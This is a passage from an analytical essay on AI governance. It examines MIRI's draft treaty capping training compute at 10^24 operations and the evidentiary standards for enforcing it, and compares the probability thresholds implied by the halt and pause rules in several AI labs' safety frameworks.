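The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk, has drafted an international agreement that avoids disputes over what a model can do by limiting the computation used to train it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 operations, roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would be legal but monitored.

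Under this rule, no one has to prove that a model has crossed a capability threshold, and a developer can't keep a run going by proving that it hasn't. The limit therefore has no halt probability. Whoever sets it judges in advance that every run above it is dangerous enough to stop. Stopping a run just above the limit is right only if the run's probability of producing a dangerous model is at least p*.

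That probability could be low if the harm is large enough, but F is also very large for a worldwide limit. Suppose the limit would delay benefits worth $100 trillion. If M is $40 trillion, the earlier figure based on a 0.1% chance of extinction, p* is 71%. If the chance of extinction is 10%, M is $4,000 trillion and p* is about 2.4%. Disagreement about such a limit is therefore likely to be mostly about the chance of extinction rather than test results.

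The draft still needs a standard of proof for violations. A state that suspects a secret training run may take protective action, which could include disabling the facilities involved, if there is "credible evidence" of a prohibited project. "Credible" describes the quality of the evidence without setting how probable the violation must be, so a defector's report could be credible and still leave a violation less likely than not.

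Wrongly stopping a training run wastes time and money, but wrongly attacking another country's data centre to enforce a treaty could start a war. Suppose a mistaken attack would cost $2 trillion and failing to stop a secret project would cost $4 trillion. The best standard for an attack is then a 33% probability that the project exists. If an inspection costs $10 billion and would reliably reveal the project in time, the parties should demand one at a probability well below 1%. An agreement that uses the same phrase to set both standards doesn't tell the parties when suspicion is strong enough for an inspection but too weak for an attack.

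### The rules on one scale

The table gives the probability of a crossing at which each rule would take effect. Where a rule has no number, the figure is based on the most natural reading of its wording.

| Rule | What triggers action | Probability at which it acts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause of some Astra work, August 2026 | The company cannot rule out a crossing | No number; 5% or 1% are plausible readings |
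| OpenAI's framework, halt at Critical | The company decides that a model has crossed | No number; 50% if a crossing need only be more likely than not |
| Anthropic's 2025 policy, added safeguards | The company cannot show that a crossing is unlikely | No number; 33% on the climate panel's scale |
| Google DeepMind's framework, possible hold | A model reaches an alert mark and safeguards may be inadequate | Depends on the mark and the accuracy of the test |
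| Affirmative safety | The developer cannot show that risk is below a limit | The risk limit divided by the chance of catastrophe after a crossing |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's safety case | A supermajority does not approve continuing | No number; depends on each member's standard and how far they disagree |
| MIRI's draft agreement | A run exceeds 10^24 operations | None; the capability of the model is irrelevant |

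OpenAI's two entries differ by a factor of at least ten, but they are compatible because the August pause was narrower than the halt in the framework. With the costs in the safeguards example, the hypothetical laboratory would also have two thresholds, adding protection at 1% and halting at 33%. At the panel's estimate of 60%, it should halt. A panel applying OpenAI's halt rule with a 50% threshold would also halt. If the estimate were 40%, that panel would let training continue, even though the expected loss would be $8.2 billion from continuing with safeguards and $6 billion from halting.
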